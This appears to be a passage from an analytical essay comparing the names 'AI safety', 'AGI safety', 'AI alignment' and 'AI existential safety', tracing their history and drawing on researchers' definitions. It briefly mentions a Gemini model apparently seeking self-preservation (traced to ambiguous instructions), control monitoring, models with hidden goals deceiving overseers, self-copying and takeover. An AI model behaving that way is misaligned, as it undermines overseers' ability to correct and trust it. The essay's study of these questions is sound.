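If AGI and current products really required different research, DeepMind's AGI safety team should have had little reason to work on current Gemini models. For years it did avoid Gemini's immediate priorities. Shah and Farquhar explained in July 2026 that these took a lot of effort and "seemed poor analogies for future risks", so the team worked on more conceptual approaches that might also apply to superintelligence. They gave three reasons for the change:

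- Current models are probably similar enough to future systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so there is a good chance that progress in aligning one will carry over to the other.
- Early choices may have lasting effects. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in language that people can read, for example, and the team wants to preserve this.
- AI research may accelerate soon. If near-future Gemini models themselves do the research that produces their successors, then those are the models to align.

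The team now studies, among other things, how fine-tuning (a late stage of training) affects Gemini's safety and why simple ways of filtering the training examples fail. In a related project, it investigated what looked like a classic AGI problem, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself. The team found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour, which made it closer to an ordinary fault.

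This counts against any boundary drawn by method or by the system under study. The team still selects projects that it expects to generalise to future AI systems, so it would have little interest in a defect peculiar to one version of Gemini. But that expectation is a forecast, and it is the same claim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini complained about. If the team's third reason is right, the forecast hardly matters, because the dangerous system would be nearly the same as the current products.

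### How separate are the researchers?

The division between safety and ethics has been bitter at times. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reported that after two public statements in 2023 about the dangers of advanced AI, some AI ethics researchers, including Gebru and Emily Bender, were outraged by the attention given to existential risk.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics research are. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 (9.5%) as mixed. Among authors with more than one paper in the collection, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

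Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the groups depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few scientists having a great many co-authors. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a better sign of separation.

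The groups also overlap. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Co-authorship data miss people who use each other's work without writing together. Since Roytburg and Miller based their idea of safety partly on "Concrete Problems", their safety group includes work on ordinary robustness. Their figures therefore show a gap between safety and ethics, but don't show one between AGI safety and the rest of AI safety.

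*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives some idea of how work within "AI safety" is distributed. It reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, where the leading examples were papers on corrigibility and on agents that modify their own code.

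Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that AI safety covers much more than existential risk. They argue that equating the two excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and leads people who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures. Someone who favours a separate name could cite the same figures to argue that a broad field pays little attention to the problems most specific to AGI.

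However, the method exaggerates the imbalance. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a large literature on noisy data. They also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, where much of the work on advanced AI appears. Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, describe safety research as centred on "scaled intelligence", deceptive behaviour and existential risk. Both pairs of researchers were studying "AI safety", but they meant different fields by it.

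### Governments change the names

Official bodies have moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security".

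As Lin and colleagues use the word, "security" would cover hackers and thieves but not a system that causes harm through its own misaligned goals. Shah and Farquhar report that the British institute collaborated with DeepMind on control monitoring, which means watching AI systems in case they act against their developers' intentions. The institute's new name therefore understates what it does. The American centre's new name does not refer to any kind of harm, so it gives even less idea of which risks the centre studies.

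In September 2026 the US government changed its term for the "AI" in "AI safety". President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies are to say "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026), but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

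"Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but in federal usage the term now also covers chatbots on agency websites. "SI safety" would therefore be as broad as "AI safety", though it sounds narrower than "AGI safety". DeepMind's 2025 paper leaves superintelligence to later work, which a federal official might take to mean that it excludes all AI. Anyone writing for federal agencies specifically about highly capable systems now needs another word for such systems, and "AGI" may serve better than before, even without an agreed definition.

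## Why did many researchers choose "AI alignment" or "AI existential safety"?

According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute at first called its subject "Friendly AI", which it defined in 2001 as the study of how to get AI systems that plan and pursue goals in the real world to benefit people without harming them. By 2014 the institute had become MIRI and wanted a more neutral name for the subject, because "friendly" made the whole problem sound like one of giving a machine the right values. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was also looking for a new name. Neither he nor MIRI liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem".

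A member of MIRI later recalled that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation. Russell said at an event that he had not coined the name. A 2002 conference paper had already discussed "value alignment". In its drafts of a new research agenda, MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished version on 23 December.

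That agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Most of the agenda concerns reliability. Four of its six topics are about designing an agent that would reliably pursue any goal, one is about agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, and only one is about how a machine could learn what to value. MIRI left "value" out of the name so that people would not mistake value learning for the whole problem.

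The word "alignment" was never used only for AGI. Russell, who kept the word "value", proposed in an essay for the website Edge that machines learn human values by watching what people do. For example, a household robot might learn that coffee is sometimes desirable by watching its owner in the morning. He wanted this research partly because misaligned machines more capable than people could cause human extinction, but also for the "much more immediate reason" that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values.

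### Rockets and bridges

Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defined the subject as how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. The article, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, compares this task to pointing a rocket. "Control problem" suggests that the rocket already points the wrong way and that someone has to wrestle with it. "AI safety" suggests that engineers first build an advanced AI and then do something extra to make it behave. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge, and Yudkowsky thought good outcomes should likewise be part of what they mean by an advanced AI.

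The comparison with bridges works for design but not for what happens after a bridge is built. Authorities inspect bridges, set weight limits and close the ones that look weak, and this is bridge safety in the ordinary sense. DeepMind's plan to monitor its models as if they were untrusted insiders is a similar precaution, and "safety" describes it well enough.

### Good outcomes or good intentions?

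Yudkowsky meant his definition to be broad, and it even covers estimates of how quickly an AI might gain ability. MIRI wanted this breadth because researchers with a narrower goal might neglect a useful technique, such as confining an AI, just because it fell outside their definition.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, preferred a much narrower definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), he called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples for H in the mistaken belief that H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A is still aligned. Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Locking an AI in a secure box isn't alignment either, because the box is there in case the AI wants something its operator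 does not.

Christiano left other problems out of the definition because he thought they were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. He admitted that the definition was imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for software to "try", and the objective its developers trained it on doesn't settle the question. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible. "What H wants" is even harder to define.

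Christiano later called Yudkowsky's definition "extremely bad" because it excludes almost nothing. Nearly everyone in AI believes that their work will help AI turn out well. If they are right, the definition covers AI ethics, efforts to share AI's benefits more fairly, and even research that simply makes AI more capable. Yet Christiano had used a broad definition himself. *AI alignment topics*, his description of research he hoped to fund, defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". He then had to add that the money was for existential risks from AI's irreversible, unintended effects on society.

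That addition shows the weakness of the broad definition. Almost everybody shares the aim it states, so it needs a second condition to mark out a field. But MIRI had a point about the narrow definition. If an AI's motives turned out to be bad, confining it might be what saved people, and a field that studied only motives would be no help. By the time Christiano began to call his own version "intent alignment", after a long argument about the history of the word, "alignment" on its own had both meanings.

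### How chatbots added an everyday sense

The word "alignment" soon acquired another meaning. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. To get a translation, a user had to, for example, type a list of English fruits with their French names, stop after "Apple" and let the model supply "Pomme". Further training made the model act as though it wanted to follow instructions. It could already do the tasks, so in this case engineers did add alignment afterwards. Yudkowsky thought the word "safety" wrongly implied this order of work.

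Researchers then began using "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want, whether its failures came from bad goals or a lack of knowledge. In its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, OpenAI wrote that models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful output "are not aligned with their users". Krueger had written in his 2021 thesis that "AI alignment" was more specific to existential risk than "AI safety". In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he reports that a researcher recently told him the opposite, that they only did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff".

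Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that people who say "alignment" now pursue at least three different ideals:

- Task reliability: the system does what people want it to do, and any output that falls short of full competence counts as misaligned.
- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
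- Takeover avoidance: the system does not work toward undesirable effects in the world, such as taking control away from people.

These ideals can conflict. Language models often "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts. Reducing hallucinations makes a model more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that doing so also makes the model more competent, and that a model with hidden goals could use its better understanding of its situation to deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they list its size as a question for future experiments. Their example of a recommender system is more convincing. A program that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers wanted while making its users addicted or polarised.

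The same measures also often serve both ideals. Filtering the training data, for instance, may prevent both kinds of harm with little loss of performance. But the ambiguity could cause legal problems. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the ideals, so an auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried that it might copy itself, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues want researchers to specify what they are aligning, and to what. This is good advice for papers, but a field's name is too short to include those details.

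### Is "AGI safety" any better?

Steven Byrnes, who excludes misuse from AGI safety, gives three reasons in *Branding* for preferring that name to "AI alignment":

- Engineers, politicians and military leaders understand "safety" and approve of it, but "alignment" means nothing to them when they first hear it.
- Many people in the field do work that isn't alignment, such as confining an AGI, limiting it to certain tasks or forecasting its arrival.
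- "Value alignment" is misleading even where it applies. If love is a human value, an AGI should help people fall in love, not fall in love itself.

The first reason has become less convincing. At the time, a reader replied that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders distinctly disliked the word "safety". Byrnes answered that he had been thinking of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has programmes with names like Safe Genes and Safe Documents. Since then, the British and American governments have both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Byrnes's third reason is sound, but Russell had already addressed it with his example of a household robot that learns to make coffee for its owner, not to want coffee itself.

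The second reason is the best of the three, but it depends on the definition of alignment. Confinement and forecasting fall outside intent alignment but well within what Yudkowsky meant by "alignment".

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, disliked "safety" for a different reason. In 2022 he complained that people kept calling him an AI safety researcher and often took the phrase to mean that building a safe but useless AGI would count as success. He counts an AGI as safe if it has at most a 50% chance of causing over a billion deaths. This standard sounds very lax, and a weak enough system would meet it trivially, but Soares wanted a system that was also powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. He thought anyone who managed both would have solved most of the alignment problem and could easily reduce the risk much further.

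A commenter replied that "AGI safety" was much better than "AI safety" and "plausibly the least bad option". The commenter argued that a system has to be fairly powerful to count as an AGI, which should rule out useless systems, and that there are other phrases, such as "safe and beneficial AGI", for the larger project of making the future go well. The commenter conceded that this defence would fail if people came to use "AGI" for less powerful systems, but had not seen much of that happening. Some people now apply the term to ordinary chatbots, which weakens the defence.

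The commenter also accepted that the name leaves out AI that transforms the world without being AGI, because they thought such AI was unlikely to appear. Other researchers considered this a serious omission.

### Danger without AGI

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses the danger of human extinction without assuming that AGI would cause it. It calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. Introducing *ARCHES* on his website, Critch described prepotence as a weaker property than AGI that is still enough for a substantial existential risk.

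"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop it. The paper suggests three abilities that might make a system prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself too fast for people to intervene, and manipulating whole nations into giving up their resources. Only the first sounds much like AGI. A system may not need general intelligence to be prepotent, just as a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow task.

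Extinction could follow because people need a particular range of temperatures, air to breathe and complicated food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. An unstoppable change to the whole planet would therefore probably make it unlivable for people, unless somebody took care to prevent that. This argument has the advantage of not requiring the system to have general intelligence or goals. However, it concerns an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system, whereas people would choose what to build. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that they cannot say how much care would be enough.

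They described existential safety as overlapping with ordinary AI safety rather than being a larger version of it. They held that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk. Solutions to those systems' safety problems could help later if they also worked on more powerful systems, but a technique that didn't might give false confidence. Work on fairness and accountability, which many people would not call safety, could also become relevant, because the ethics of how people govern AI could become a matter of survival if AI came to have a much greater effect on the world.

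They also thought that earlier research under the names "AI safety", "AGI safety" and "long-term AI safety" had focused too much on one person instructing one AI system. If such a system worked well, its makers would want to sell copies, competitors would imitate it and outsiders would demand a share of control, so there would soon be many systems serving many people. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms interacted and caused a sudden stock-market crash, and more powerful systems could interact in more damaging ways.

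### Would aligned systems be enough?

Critch (2020) went further in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, writing that contributions to AI alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety". Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that if AI systems might become much more competent than people while trying to do things nobody wants, giving developers better control over what the systems try to do directly reduces that risk. Firms, governments and markets could then use aligned systems, much as they already use people.

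Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on what each person can do does not make a society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see how they worked and that they were fair. He thought existential catastrophe was more likely to come from such social failures than from systems that disobeyed their makers.

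The disagreement is about whether existing institutions could cope with many obedient and very capable machines, and neither side had much evidence about that. Critch's claim about alignment is stronger than his argument needs. Even if obedient systems can wreck a society, disobedient ones could too, so alignment research would still remove one of the dangers.

In a later, more moderate argument, Krueger says that alignment matters but that people who equate "solving alignment" with preventing catastrophe assume the other dangers don't exist. AI systems could be perfectly aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people, or a small group could use obedient systems to stage a coup. He also points out that training a system to be aligned is different from being able to tell whether the training worked. The term "existential safety" covers all of these problems, and he says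 people popularised it to counter the dilution of "AI safety".

A practical drawback of "AI existential safety" is that people easily shorten it to "AI safety", which can also refer to the safety of self-driving cars. Krueger observes that people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, though the term also covers other concerns. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers plain "AI safety" good enough, arguing that what matters is that people keep control of their future, not that AI shares their values. One reply to the post quotes a definition of AI safety that covers both controlling AI systems and aligning them.

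"Existential" can also mislead, because it sounds as though it refers only to extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses the wider meaning, which includes catastrophes that people might survive. Critch and Krueger limited themselves to extinction because it was more concrete and easier to agree on.

### Five projects under four names

The table sorts five imaginary projects by these definitions. "Disputed" marks the cells where people who use the same name would give different answers.

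| Project | AI safety | AGI safety | AI alignment | AI existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a car's vision in fog | Disputed: yes in the broad sense, no in the narrow one | No | Disputed: yes as task reliability, no as intent alignment | Only as part of a plan to reduce existential risk |
| Making a chatbot follow instructions | Disputed: yes in the broad sense if it prevents harm, no in the narrow one | Only if the results should carry over to AGI | Disputed: yes in the everyday sense; as intent alignment, only if it changes what the chatbot tries to do | Only as part of a plan to reduce existential risk |
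| Confining an AGI with bad goals | Yes | Yes | Disputed: yes in Yudkowsky's sense, no as intent alignment | Yes |
| Stopping a group from seizing power with an obedient AGI | Yes | Disputed: yes if misuse counts, otherwise no | Disputed: yes in Yudkowsky's sense, no as intent alignment | Disputed: yes if permanent oppression counts, no if only extinction does |
| Preventing a gradual loss of human influence to AI-run firms | Yes | Disputed: some include effects on society, others leave them out | Disputed: yes in Yudkowsky's sense, no as intent alignment | Yes |

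"AI alignment" is disputed in every row of the table because people disagree about whether an AI should be aligned with its operator's wishes, its developer's specifications or the interests of humanity. In the case of the obedient AGI, success at intent alignment is part of the danger, because the group could not rely on a system that refused its orders.

Whether the same project belongs to "AGI safety" can also depend on who the group is, because DeepMind's definition of misuse excludes harm that the developer intends.

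Only one of the table's cells for "AI existential safety" is disputed, but two others depend on the researcher's plans. The Future of Life Institute says that work on preventing car collisions does not automatically qualify, and accepts it only as part of a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk. That condition is sensible, though a researcher who needed a grant could probably write such a plan for ordinary car-safety work.
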